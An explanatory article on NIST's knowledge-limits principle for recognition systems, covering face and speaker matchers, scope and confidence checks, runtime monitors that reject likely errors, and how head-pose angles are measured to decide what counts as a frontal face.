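# Knowledge limits in recognition systems: detecting and refusing inputs outside the conditions a model was designed and tested for

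## What the requirement says and where it came from

A recognition system is software that assigns an identity or a class to an input, such as a name to a face, a speaker to a voice recording, or a diagnosis to a medical scan. Engineers design and test each system for a limited range of inputs. Outside that range, there are no good grounds for relying on its answers, and even inside it some answers are too uncertain to give. This boundary is the system's knowledge limit, and most recognition systems keep answering beyond it. In 2020, two researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, proposed that a system should withhold its answer in such cases and alert the people who run it. Their example came from face recognition, which shows why the software does not stop by itself.

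### How a face matcher reaches an answer

The US National Academies, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), divide a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture, often rotates and centres it, and resizes it to a small square, commonly between 112 and 256 pixels a side. A neural network trained on many labelled photographs turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator computes a single number, the similarity score, from two templates. One common method treats the templates as vectors *a* and *b* and measures the angle between them, for instance through its cosine, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). The smaller the angle, the higher the score. The system's owner sets a threshold, often on the vendor's advice, and the software declares a match when the score reaches it.

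The score is a number on a scale the developer chose, not a probability. The National Academies list scales such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3. A score of 0.9 from one product does not mean a 90 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person, and a 0.9 from another product may mean something quite different.

In one-to-one comparison, a matcher compares a new picture, the probe image, with one stored picture, the reference image, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In one-to-many identification, or search, it compares the probe with every reference image in a database and ranks the results. In both tasks, the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the software wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly declares different. Raising the similarity threshold for declaring a match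 lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so testers usually fix one rate, such as a false match rate of one in 10,000, and report the other.

Searching a large database requires a higher threshold because each search makes many comparisons. At a rate of one false match in 10,000 comparisons, searching 12 million strangers' faces would produce about 1,200 false matches. Criminal investigators commonly use no threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for a human reviewer to sort through. The National Academies point out that, with this setup, every search for someone who is not in the database returns false candidates.

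None of these steps checks whether the pictures resemble the ones the engineers had in mind. Suppose someone gives a matcher built for frontal faces two pictures of people in profile. If the detector finds a face in each, it cuts out two squares of the standard size, and the network turns them into two lists of the standard length. The cosine formula gives a number for any two such lists, unless either is all zeros. That number looks just like the score for a pair of passport photographs, and the threshold converts it into "match" or "no match" in the same way.

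Poor photographs can cause errors in either direction. A low score may mean that the photographs show two different people, or that they show the same person and one is bad. Very low resolution or extreme overexposure can also produce falsely high scores between strangers. Performance can drop steeply. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots, which followed a formal standard and showed cooperative subjects. But no algorithm succeeded with one blurred, shadowed picture of the Boston Marathon bomber taken from above.

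Matchers already refuse some inputs. If the detector finds no face, there is no template and so no score. Developers can also configure the template generator to produce nothing when the picture is poor. But a sharp, well-lit profile view could pass both checks.

### From "or" to "and"

*Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020) directly addresses the profile case. Three of the principles concern explanations. A system should give reasons for its decisions, users should be able to understand those reasons, and they should describe what the system actually did. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, concerns whether the system should decide at all: "The system only produces decisions under the conditions it was designed and tested."

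Phillips and Przybocki give the example of a pair of non-frontal face images. A face recognition system can judge how similar the two faces are, but if its engineers designed it for frontal faces, Phillips and Przybocki would prohibit the comparison and have the system alert its operators. They describe this as a mechanism to "punt on the answer" that, unlike their principle of explanation accuracy, requires no evidence of truth. They would prohibit the comparison because the input doesn't match the design, even though the system might well have judged the pair correctly. Software can look for that mismatch without knowing who is in the pictures.

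In a case study on speaker recognition, Phillips and Przybocki describe a bank's system that compares a caller's voice with a stored sample and returns true or false. They suggest expanding the threshold to include a no-decision range for poor data, too few speech samples, or a caller who is yelling, crying or laughing. With a single threshold, a bad recording of the right customer can score so low that the system rejects the customer as a different person. A no-decision range lets the bank ask the customer to try again.

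In August 2020 NIST published a broader version of the requirement, covering AI systems in general. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) removed testing from the one-line definition and added a condition about confidence. A system was to operate only within its design conditions "or when the system reaches a sufficient confidence in its output".

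More than fifty people and organisations responded to NIST's invitation for public comments. Tsuei (2020), a graduate student researching uncertainty in robotics who also worked for the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, asked NIST to change the "or" to "and", above all for safety-critical systems. Machine learning theory assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A model may happen to do well on other data, but Tsuei argued that such cases should require extra testing, just as aircraft certification requires extra testing when builders use off-the-shelf parts in ways the parts' designers never intended.

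The final text, which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published that September, has the "and". A system operates only "under conditions for which it was designed and when it reaches sufficient confidence". The two versions agree on the easy cases and part company on the rest:

| Input | Draft of 2020 ("or") | Final text of 2021 ("and") |
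|---|---|---|
| Within the design conditions, high confidence | Answer | Answer |
| Within the design conditions, low confidence | Answer | Refuse |
| Outside the design conditions, high confidence | Answer | Refuse |
| Outside the design conditions, low confidence | Refuse | Refuse |

The third row is the dangerous case. It includes a frontal-face matcher that gives two profile images a very high score, if its operators treat a high score as confidence. Under "or", the system could answer based on that score alone. Confidence figures can be badly wrong even on ordinary inputs. Tsuei cited work by Guo and colleagues on modern image classifiers, in which only about 60 percent of classifications made with 90 percent confidence were correct. A rule that allows the system to answer on an unsuitable input when confidence is high relies on the confidence figure where there is least reason to trust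 it.

It is less clear why the word changed. After a workshop in January 2021, NIST (2021) announced that it expected to revise the draft in light of the comments and discussion. The change matches Tsuei's request, but that does not prove that the comment caused it. Omaar and Castro (2020), of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, quoted a longer passage from the draft, under which systems should identify cases they were not designed or approved for, or in which their answers are not reliable. A system that refuses on either ground answers only when both conditions hold. The longer passage therefore already required what "and" requires, and the change may just have corrected a mistake in the short definition.

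Using "and" has a drawback in the second row. Hyatt (2020) agreed that the design conditions should always apply, but wanted to let a system answer without high confidence if it supplied a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty, meaning one that matches how often it is right. Someone weighing a risk may find it useful to know that one possibility has a 50 percent chance and another 25 percent, and people often act on imperfect knowledge. This is a fair point where a person will weigh the figures, but it is harder to apply to a face matcher, because its similarity score is not a probability. Someone would first have to work out how scores translate into chances of being right for the kind of pictures in use.

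### The apple and the blurred bird

Phillips and colleagues illustrate the final text with a system that classifies birds by species. A picture of an apple is outside the system's domain, so a suitable reply is that it could find no bird. If a user submits a picture of a bird too blurred to identify, the system's confidence in the most likely species falls below an internal threshold, and it can reply that it found a bird but the image quality is too low to identify the species.

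These examples call for two different tests. A scope check tests whether the input falls within the stated conditions, which are the written list of input conditions the system was designed and tested for. This can be checked without knowing the right answer. A confidence check tests whether the system's estimated chance of being right is high enough for it to answer. Under the 2021 wording, an input has to pass both.

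Whether the blurred bird is out of scope, like the apple, or only uncertain depends largely on the conditions the engineers wrote down for the product. If those conditions include a minimum sharpness, the photograph fails the scope check and the model's confidence no longer matters. If they mention only birds, it passes, and the confidence check has to catch it.

Boggs (2020), of the technology contractor Leidos, thought the blurred bird was the wrong example of a knowledge limit. Boggs called it an information limit, because the picture does not contain enough information for anyone to name the species. A true knowledge limit would be a clear photograph of a species the system never learned. Both checks can miss this case. A scope check that looks only for a bird and a sharp picture would accept the photograph, and the classifier may then confidently name the most similar species it has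 learned. Face searches have a similar problem when the person is not in the database. The National Academies report that algorithms cannot yet declare such a person absent without becoming worse at finding people who are present.

The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles and argued that a single score or probability could not satisfy it. A model may give a middling score both to an input near the border between two classes it has learned and to one far from anything in its training data. The first is a hard case within the system's competence, but the second is a sign that the system may not suit the task, which is a good reason to keep the two checks separate. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, complained that NIST's draft cited no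 literature to support dividing knowledge limits into two types.

In the most sceptical comment, *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Hadjimichael (2020) of the research organisation MITRE doubted that the principle was feasible or useful. Hadjimichael argued that a classifier trained only to tell bird species apart "cannot help but find a bird", because it has no category for "not a bird". If a classifier can instead give every species a low probability, the user can already see that the answer is unreliable, so the principle adds nothing.

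The first half of this is right about the classifier, but engineers can put another component in front of it. In face matchers, a detector already stops the process before any comparison if it finds no face. A head-pose check could reject a face in profile at the same point. The second half holds only if unfamiliar inputs reliably produce low probabilities and somebody looks at those probabilities, but some users may see only "match" or "no match".

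### Designed, tested and approved

Hadjimichael also observed that people successfully use many systems in ways the designers never intended, and that what a tool can do may differ from what it was designed to do. The successive NIST texts leave this unsettled because their wording varies. Phillips and Przybocki write "designed and tested" in their definition but "designed or tested" in their explanation of it. In the 2021 text, Phillips and colleagues write of cases that systems were not "designed or approved" to handle.

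Design is what the engineers intended, testing is what somebody measured, and approval is permission from whoever is responsible for the system's use. Suppose engineers design a matcher to tolerate heads turned by 30 degrees, but the testers have only frontal photographs. The matcher is then designed for turned heads but hasn't been tested on them. A researcher might also find that a frontal matcher does well on profiles, which gives some evidence for a use that nobody designed it for. A police force might approve the same matcher for pictures from street cameras when nobody has designed or tested it for them. The National Academies note that developers rarely train their models on data from the setting where the system ends up, so the risk of such a gap is real.

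The gap also raises the question of who should be responsible for the limits. Omaar and Castro objected that NIST had confused the duties of developers, who create a system, with those of operators, who use it. They argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use, and that only operators can verify that a system is working under the conditions it was designed for. But operators can do that only if developers have specified those conditions, and developers are also better placed to build a check for them into the software.

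Approval is different, because it often depends on facts that are not in the picture. Comparing the same two passport photographs might be permitted at a border and forbidden in a shop. The pixels can't show which case applies, so an operator has to enforce that limit by controlling who may run a search and for what purpose. For the image itself, "designed and tested" is the better standard. The 2021 definition is weaker because it kept only design, and an engineer's intention that a matcher should handle turned heads is not evidence that it does.

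## Being inside the limits is not the same as being right

When Phillips and Przybocki write that the knowledge limits principle "doesn't require evidence of truth", they mean the truth about the answer, such as who is in two photographs. A scope check still depends on facts about the input, and software that misjudges the angle of a head will make the wrong decision. But the software can estimate that angle from the picture alone, without the outside information needed to name an unknown person.

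### Correct, explained and allowed

An operator can ask whether an answer is correct, whether any explanation truly describes how the software reached it, and whether the case is one the software may answer. NIST calls the first decision accuracy and the second explanation accuracy, and the third is the subject of the knowledge limits principle. Phillips and Przybocki treat the first two as independent and describe two ways the explanation of a correct answer can fail. It can be absurd, as when software reports that an object is a car because it has two legs and three wings. It can also be sensible but untrue, as when the software cites the object's size and four wheels but had really matched the object to a car in its training data.

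Vision-language models, which take in pictures and reply in text, now provide real examples. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, gave four of them 200,000 pairs of faces and asked for a similarity score between 0 and 1 with a written justification. One model gave two different people a score of 0.92, citing the shape of the eyes, the bridge and tip of the nose, and the jawline. The researchers judged this justification specific and coherent, although the decision was wrong. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, found that even when such models decide correctly, their explanations often rest on facial attributes that nobody can verify or that the model has invented.

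An explanation can fit the picture without describing what produced the score, so a coherent explanation may still be inaccurate in NIST's sense. Estrada-Real and colleagues note that no ground truth exists for the visual evidence behind an identity decision. This makes explanation accuracy hard to check even in a laboratory where the researchers know every identity.

In another of their pairs, two models classified two pictures of the same person as showing different people, and one model's justification listed differences in gender, jawline and hair. Estrada-Real and colleagues suspect that a second face in the first picture and the person's strongly turned head caused the errors. A scope check on the number of faces and the angle of the head could have stopped the comparison, regardless of the justification.

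The 2021 wording complicates the remark about truth because Phillips and colleagues also require sufficient confidence, and a confidence score means little until someone has compared it with answers known to be right or wrong. After that comparison, confidence can be checked on a live input without knowing the right answer. Of the three requirements, only the one about permitted cases can be checked from the live input's conditions alone.

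### A thousand pairs

In a hypothetical test, a frontal-face matcher compares 1,000 pairs of faces whose identities the testers know. It gets 8 of the 800 pairs in which both faces are frontal wrong (1 percent), and 30 of the 200 pairs in which they are not (15 percent).

A perfect scope check refuses all 200 non-frontal pairs. It stops 30 of the 38 errors, but it also refuses 170 pairs that the matcher would have answered correctly. The other 8 errors are on frontal pairs, which the check accepts because their conditions are not unusual. Coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, falls to 80 percent. Selective risk, the error rate among the inputs it answers, falls from 3.8 percent to 1 percent.

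A perfect error detector would refuse only the 38 wrong answers. Coverage would be 96.2 percent and selective risk zero.

| Case | Pairs | Scope check | Perfect error detector | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the conditions, right | 792 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Inside the conditions, wrong | 8 | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Outside the conditions, right | 170 | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
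| Outside the conditions, wrong | 30 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The two rules disagree about 178 pairs, and which rule is wrong on them depends on the aim. If the aim is to stay within the stated conditions, the error detector makes 8 false refusals (refusing an input inside the conditions) and 170 missed limits (answering an input outside them). If the aim is to prevent errors, the scope check refuses 170 good answers and allows 8 bad ones.

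The comparison makes the error detector look better than it is, because nobody can build a perfect one. A matcher has only two possible answers, so if a component could always detect when "match" was wrong, it would also show that the right answer was "no match". That component would be a perfect matcher and could replace the original. Real error detectors rely on signs such as low confidence or unusual activity inside the network, and they miss some errors.

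### Refusing answers that would have been right

Refusing those 170 pairs has to be justified, usually on the grounds that there is no measured error rate for the answers and nobody can tell at the time which of them are right.

Whether to refuse the 200 non-frontal pairs depends on their error rate as a group. Nobody can tell which of the system's answers for these pairs are right, which is a reason to treat them as a group. That alone doesn't justify refusing them, because nobody can tell which 8 of the 800 frontal pairs are errors either. The system answers all 800, and this is reasonable because a test put their error rate at 1 percent.

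Often nobody knows that rate, and an operator can't work it out from the data they already have. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this for classifiers in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose the operator knows the joint distribution of inputs *x* and correct labels *y* in the familiar data, and the distribution of the new inputs, but has no labels for the new inputs. Accuracy on the new inputs depends on *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the input, which may have changed in any way under the new conditions. The operator can determine the accuracy only if some assumption about the change narrows *p*(*y*|*x*) to one possibility.

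Their example has two classes whose inputs follow two bell curves, and new data that mix the curves in different proportions. Each input may still have the same probability of each label as before, or each class may look the way it always did while one has become more common. The new inputs are identical in both cases but the classifier's error rate differs, so any method that estimates the error rate correctly in one case will be wrong in the other. An operator who has non-frontal face pairs without identity labels has much the same problem. Even if the scores look ordinary, the operator can't tell from them whether a given score still means "same person" as often as it did for frontal faces.

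Garg and colleagues offer a practical way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it equals the model's measured accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method assumes that the threshold still works under the new conditions, and it estimates average accuracy for a whole batch without showing which answers are right.

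The invented test, though, measured the error rate on non-frontal pairs, so a lack of testing is no longer a good reason to refuse them. An operator can still refuse them because 15 percent is too many errors for the purpose, or the developer can add some of those poses to the conditions, with their own error rate. Two hundred pairs is a small sample for this. If they were chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 21 percent, and the average may hide good results on slightly turned heads and terrible ones on profiles.

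### The case for catching errors instead

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor, a component that watches a model and rejects unsafe answers, should try to detect the model's errors directly. The paper defines the model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. An ideal monitor accepts these inputs and rejects all others. The paper criticizes out-of-distribution detection, which tries to reject inputs unlike the training data, as a stand-in for this task.

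One of their complaints is that nobody can say where unfamiliarity begins. An image classifier in their paper was right on 94 percent of unaltered pictures, 80 percent at a brightness factor of two, 55 percent at three and 38 percent at four, with no obvious point at which the pictures became unfamiliar. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make a similar complaint using a hypothetical classifier that separates apes from bears. If it is shown a breed of ape missing from its training data, people can argue about whether the picture is an outlier, but not about whether the classifier got it wrong.

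This objection has less force against written conditions, because anyone can apply a limit such as "heads turned no more than 15 degrees." But a clear limit can still be in the wrong place, and the rest of the argument applies to written conditions too. Guérin and colleagues used the known source of each image to simulate a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught across 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector caught less than 93 percent of the errors in the median case, and the errors it missed were on familiar images. It did worse on images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation and on images doctored by an attacker, where it also rejected many correct answers.

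Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, provide figures for a check on written conditions. Their model finds the runway in pictures that simulate an aircraft's approach. The conditions include a landing cone, a set of ranges for position and attitude, such as a distance of at most three nautical miles and a roll of at most ten degrees. The check reads these values from data about the flight, not from the picture. A second check looks for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges in the picture, and a third for unusual activity inside the model. On 2,212 test images the results were as follows, in percent of all images except in the last column, which follows from the others:

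| Check | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused | Wrong answers let through | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Written conditions | 4.6 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| Unfamiliar picture | 4.1 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| Activity inside the model | 4.0 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 10.5 | 17.7 |

Refusing images on conditions alone stopped only slightly more errors than refusing at random would have. The conditions check refused about a fifth of the images, and the model was wrong on 22 percent of those, compared with 20 percent of the images the check accepted. The check stopped errors on 4.6 percent of all images, while refusing the same number at random would have stopped errors on about 4.1 percent. The check on the model's internal activity refused half as many images and stopped nearly as many errors.

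Dario and colleagues point out that the three checks together reject about half of the errors. But the checks also refuse 41 percent of the images, and the remaining answers are only slightly more reliable than before. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. Their model was unusual in that it learned only from images inside the landing cone and still coped about as well outside it. In the invented face test, the error rate outside the conditions is fifteen times the rate inside, and the scope check does much better. The value of a boundary depends on the difference between the error rates inside and outside it, and developers should measure that difference before they defend the boundary.

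### What the error detector cannot see

The best reply comes from the same paper, in which Dario and colleagues added brightness, blur, fog or noise to the test images. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 percent of images. The check on its internal activity caught errors on only 4.7 percent of all images and missed errors on 76.9 percent. This kind of detector learns what normal activity looks like from familiar data and relies on the same model that the noise has disrupted, so it can fail when the model does.

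The check for unfamiliar pictures caught every one of those errors, but only by refusing every image. With the lightest noise, it refused 99.8 percent of images, although the model was still right on 68 percent. The check on written conditions could not have helped, because noise in the picture doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position. Dario and colleagues included "clear daylight" in their conditions, but that gives no protection unless something measures the weather.

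Guérin and colleagues could answer that better testing would solve this. They recommend including unfamiliar samples when researchers measure how well a monitor catches errors, and they note that this is easy with labelled data. This is good advice, but once developers have collected and labelled non-frontal pairs, those pairs are no longer untested, and the case for refusing them has to rest on the results. Inputs that nobody thought to collect are harder to deal with because these tests can't include them.

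Treating every correct answer as part of the model's scope also creates a problem. Suppose a matcher does no better than a coin toss on profiles. Half of its answers will still be right, and the ideal monitor of Guérin and colleagues would let those through. No operator could rely on them, because they were right only by chance. A bank or a police force needs answers from a process that is usually right in such cases, which is a property of a group of cases rather than of a single answer.

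Joris Guérin is also a co-author of the runway paper, which puts the check on conditions first, then the check for unfamiliar pictures, then the error detector. Dario and colleagues accept that a model may succeed outside its conditions but hold that such inputs should not reach it. They state this as a rule, with little argument. For a face matcher, this order makes sense if the conditions come from tests, but less so if the developer just listed what the training photographs contained.

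### When the two aims agree

The conflict disappears when none of the available answers could be right. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) defines unfamiliar inputs this way and gives the example of a car shown to a pet classifier. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong, so a monitor that refuses every car refuses only errors. Guérin and colleagues agree about such inputs, but object that the monitor must also catch errors on pets. Non-frontal faces are different because two profile images either show the same person or don't, so the matcher can still be right.

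Where the aims do pull apart, a developer can put both into one rule. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best possible rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The rule adds two quantities and refuses when the sum is too high:

*r*(*x*) + *λ* · *g*(*x*)

*r*(*x*) is the expected error if the input is familiar, *g*(*x*) is how many times more likely the input is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one, and *λ* sets how heavily unfamiliarity counts. When *λ* is zero, the system refuses only inputs with high expected error, and when *λ* is large, it refuses mainly unfamiliar ones. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also lets the user set this balance. NIST's "and" is stricter than a sum because no amount of confidence can make up for a failed scope check.

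The sum's accuracy depends on its estimates. Developers can estimate *r*(*x*) from labelled familiar data, but as *g*(*x*) grows, there are fewer such data near the input and the estimate becomes less trustworthy. Researchers have also done little to test the two aims together, according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), which describes evaluation on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at once as more realistic than the usual separate tests. For a frontal-face matcher, a combined test would need frontal and non-frontal pairs in roughly the proportions the operator expects, with known identities for all pairs.

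## Stating the conditions and measuring head pose

A scope check compares a measurement with a written limit, and the description "built for frontal faces" provides neither. The developer has to choose the angles that describe head pose, decide how far each may differ from a frontal view, and find software that can measure them in a picture. The limits should come from tests of the matcher and should allow for measurement error.

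### What counts as frontal

Yaw is a turn of the head to the left or right, as when someone shakes their head. Pitch is a tilt up or down, as in a nod, and roll is a tilt towards one shoulder. All three are zero when a face points straight at the camera, and a full profile has a yaw of 90 degrees. The angles describe the head relative to the camera, so a camera above a doorway records a nonzero pitch even when the person looks straight ahead.

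Roll usually does the least harm. Grother, Ngan and colleagues (2017), in *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, a NIST test for the US intelligence community's research agency, point out that software can correct it by finding the eyes and rotating the picture until they are level. Yaw and pitch hide part of the face, which rotating the picture can't restore. Combined turns, as when someone is lying down, are harder still.

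Standards for identity photographs already describe a frontal face. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* that passport rules commonly require a frontal viewpoint, open eyes, a neutral expression and a uniform background. The international standard ISO/IEC 39794-5, published in 2019, refines these rules and will apply to electronic passports from 2030.

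The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which registers non-EU nationals at the external borders of the Schengen area, uses an older text, the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 19794-5. According to Busch (2026), in *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*, the system started on 12 October 2025, and 29 countries operate it together with the EU agency eu-LISA. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires facial images in the system to meet that edition's requirements for the "frontal image type". A developer who writes "frontal as defined in the ISO standard" should therefore name the standard and the edition.

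These rules are meant to produce good reference photographs. They don't show where a particular matcher starts to fail, and a matcher may cope well with a picture that a passport office would reject. ISO/IEC (2025) distinguishes three uses in its requirements for software that measures face images: collecting reference photographs for identity documents, enrolling people in a system, and taking probe images that need an immediate response. Busch gives a border kiosk as an example of enrolling people and an automated gate as an example of taking probe images.

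The usual target for a reference photograph is zero degrees on all three axes. Nobody holds their head at exactly zero, so a program needs a tolerance in degrees. When Grother and colleagues tested matchers on news photographs, they counted faces with up to 15 degrees of yaw in either direction as near frontal. That limit is the example here, although another matcher may need a narrower one or work with a wider one.

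### From a flat picture to an angle

Software commonly starts by locating landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the edge of the jaw. OFIQ, an open-source program for checking face images, locates 98 of them. Two landmarks are enough to measure roll. If one eye is *h* pixels higher than the other and *w* pixels to the side of it, the roll is the angle whose tangent is *h*/*w*.

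Yaw needs some knowledge of the head's depth. Suppose the tip of the nose sticks out in front of the eyes by a distance *d*, and the eyes are a distance *e* apart. When the head turns by an angle *θ* in front of a distant camera, the distance between the eyes in the picture shrinks to *e* cos *θ*, and the nose tip moves sideways from the midpoint between the eyes by *d* sin *θ*. Dividing the second by the first gives

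sideways shift / visible eye distance = (*d*/*e*) tan *θ*

The software can measure the left side in pixels. If it assumes a typical value for *d*/*e*, it can solve for *θ*.

The formula also shows where errors come from. If a nose sticks out by half the eye distance, the yaw is 15 degrees and the eyes appear 60 pixels apart, the nose tip is about 8 pixels off centre, and misplacing it by one pixel changes the estimated yaw by nearly 2 degrees. If the eyes appear only 20 pixels apart, the same one-pixel mistake changes the estimate by about 5 degrees. Differences between faces also cause errors. If someone's nose sticks out 20 percent further than the software assumes, a true yaw of 15 degrees is estimated as about 18.

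A fuller method uses many landmarks and a three-dimensional model of a head. The model supplies a position *X*ᵢ in space for each landmark, and the picture supplies a position *u*ᵢ in pixels. The software searches for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that make the model's points, once projected onto the picture, land as close as possible to the real ones:

minimise Σ ‖*u*ᵢ − *P*(*R X*ᵢ + *t*)‖²

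*P* is the camera's projection from space to picture. Once the fit is good enough, the software splits *R* into yaw, pitch and roll. Using many landmarks averages out some of their individual errors, but a generic model still fits some faces badly, and in a profile view the far eye and cheek are hidden. Other programs train a neural network to estimate the angles directly from the pixels. This requires training pictures labeled with head angles, and errors in those labels carry over into the estimates.

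### How accurate the measurements are

NIST tests such software on pictures that the developers have never seen. By August 2025, Yang and colleagues had yaw results for 40 algorithms, some of them successive versions from one company. They used three sets of well-lit pictures with plain backgrounds. The table gives the average size of the error in degrees for the best algorithm, the middle of the field and the worst:

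| Set | Images | Source of the true angle | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,267 | Position of a camera placed to one side | 5.0 | 11.4 | 69.6 |
| 2 | 11,338 | Position of a target the person turned to look at | 9.6 | 12.5 | 43.7 |
| 3 | 288 | A computer-generated head rotated to match the picture | 2.4 | 4.4 | 16.8 |

The ranking of algorithms depends heavily on the set. An algorithm from the company Innovatrics had the smallest error on the third set, but its error averaged 21 degrees on the first, where 28 others did better. Part of the error on the second set may come from the recorded angles, since people who look at a target to one side can turn their eyes further than their heads.

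The way NIST counts failures affects the reported error as much. The project's first report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2023), gave median errors, and an early algorithm from the German company Secunet had the lowest on the first set, at 2.9 degrees. In the 2025 results, the same algorithm has a mean error of 41.2 degrees on that set. NIST had switched from medians to means and now counts an error of 45 degrees whenever an algorithm finds no face. A mean so close to 45 suggests that this algorithm found no face in most of the pictures.

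For a scope check, a missing face is less serious than a wrong angle, because the program can refuse the picture. A wrong angle makes the program refuse a frontal face reported at 40 degrees of yaw, or accept a profile reported at 5 degrees. Developers should therefore ask for the two kinds of failure separately. They also need the error measured near their own limit, because the first two sets extend to 90 degrees and an average over them could combine good measurements at 15 degrees with very poor ones at 80.

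Some algorithms in the test report head turns in the opposite direction. This does no harm if the limit applies only to the size of the angle. But a program that takes angles from two products could treat heads turned in opposite directions as facing the same way.

Roll is much easier to measure. Most algorithms were within 2 degrees on average when NIST rotated mugshots by up to 30 degrees. Pitch is harder to measure, partly because, as Yang and colleagues note, zero pitch is less well defined than zero yaw or roll. In March 2024 NIST raised all the true pitch values in one of its sets by 10 degrees after finding a systematic offset, which may have come from a different definition of a level head. An error like that would use up most of a 15-degree tolerance, so a written pitch limit should include a definition of zero pitch.

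### The margin around a 15-degree limit

Suppose a matcher has passed its tests for yaw up to 15 degrees, and the pose software is never wrong by more than 5 degrees. If the program refuses every picture with a measured yaw above 15 degrees, it will correctly accept heads turned by less than 10 degrees and refuse those turned by more than 20. It may wrongly refuse a head turned by 10 to 15 degrees, or wrongly accept one turned by 15 to 20.

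The developer can ensure that the program refuses every head turned beyond the limit by setting the refusal point at a measured 10 degrees, 5 degrees below the limit. However, the program may then refuse any head turned by more than 5 degrees. If the refusal point is 20 degrees instead, the program refuses no head inside the limit but accepts some turned by almost 25 degrees.

Real errors have no such ceiling. NIST's figures are averages, and an average of 5 degrees includes some much larger errors. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average size of 5 degrees corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.3. The shares of pictures that the program would accept are then:

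| True yaw | Accepted when the program refuses above 15° | Accepted when it refuses above 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98% | 89% |
| 5° | 94% | 78% |
| 10° | 79% | 50% |
| 15° | 50% | 21% |
| 20° | 21% | 6% |
| 25° | 6% | 1% |

Which column is better depends on how many people turn their heads and how long a refusal delays them. Suppose 1,000 travellers use a kiosk, of whom 900 face the camera squarely and 100 have turned their heads by 20 degrees. If the program refuses above 15 degrees, it accepts about 21 of the turned heads and refuses 15 of the frontal ones. If it refuses above 10 degrees, it accepts only 6 turned heads but refuses 100 frontal ones. The stricter rule therefore prevents about 15 missed limits but adds 85 false refusals. That may be reasonable if a refused traveller only has to look at the camera again for two seconds, but not if they have to wait an hour for an officer.

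Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing. Someone whose head is turned by 20 degrees has a 21 percent chance of passing once under the looser rule, but about a 51 percent chance of passing at least once in three tries if the errors are independent. Errors on the same face are probably related, so the true figure may well be lower. A kiosk that takes several frames could instead average their angles, which reduces random error. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant error such as NIST's 10-degree offset, which the developer has to find and correct before setting a margin.

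### Finding the limit by testing

So far the 15-degree limit has been an assumption. To measure it, a developer needs pairs of pictures with known identities and many different head angles. The matcher compares each pair at the similarity threshold it will use in service. The developer then sorts the pairs by yaw, say in steps of 5 degrees, and plots the false non-match rate and the false match rate for each step. The developer should then set the limit below the first step where either rate is too high for the purpose.

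Each step needs enough pairs. If a matcher makes no errors on 300 independent same-person pairs, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that its false non-match rate at that step is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that a false match rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent pairs of different people, again with no errors. A few dozen profile pictures can reveal a very high error rate, but they are too few to justify including profiles in the stated conditions.

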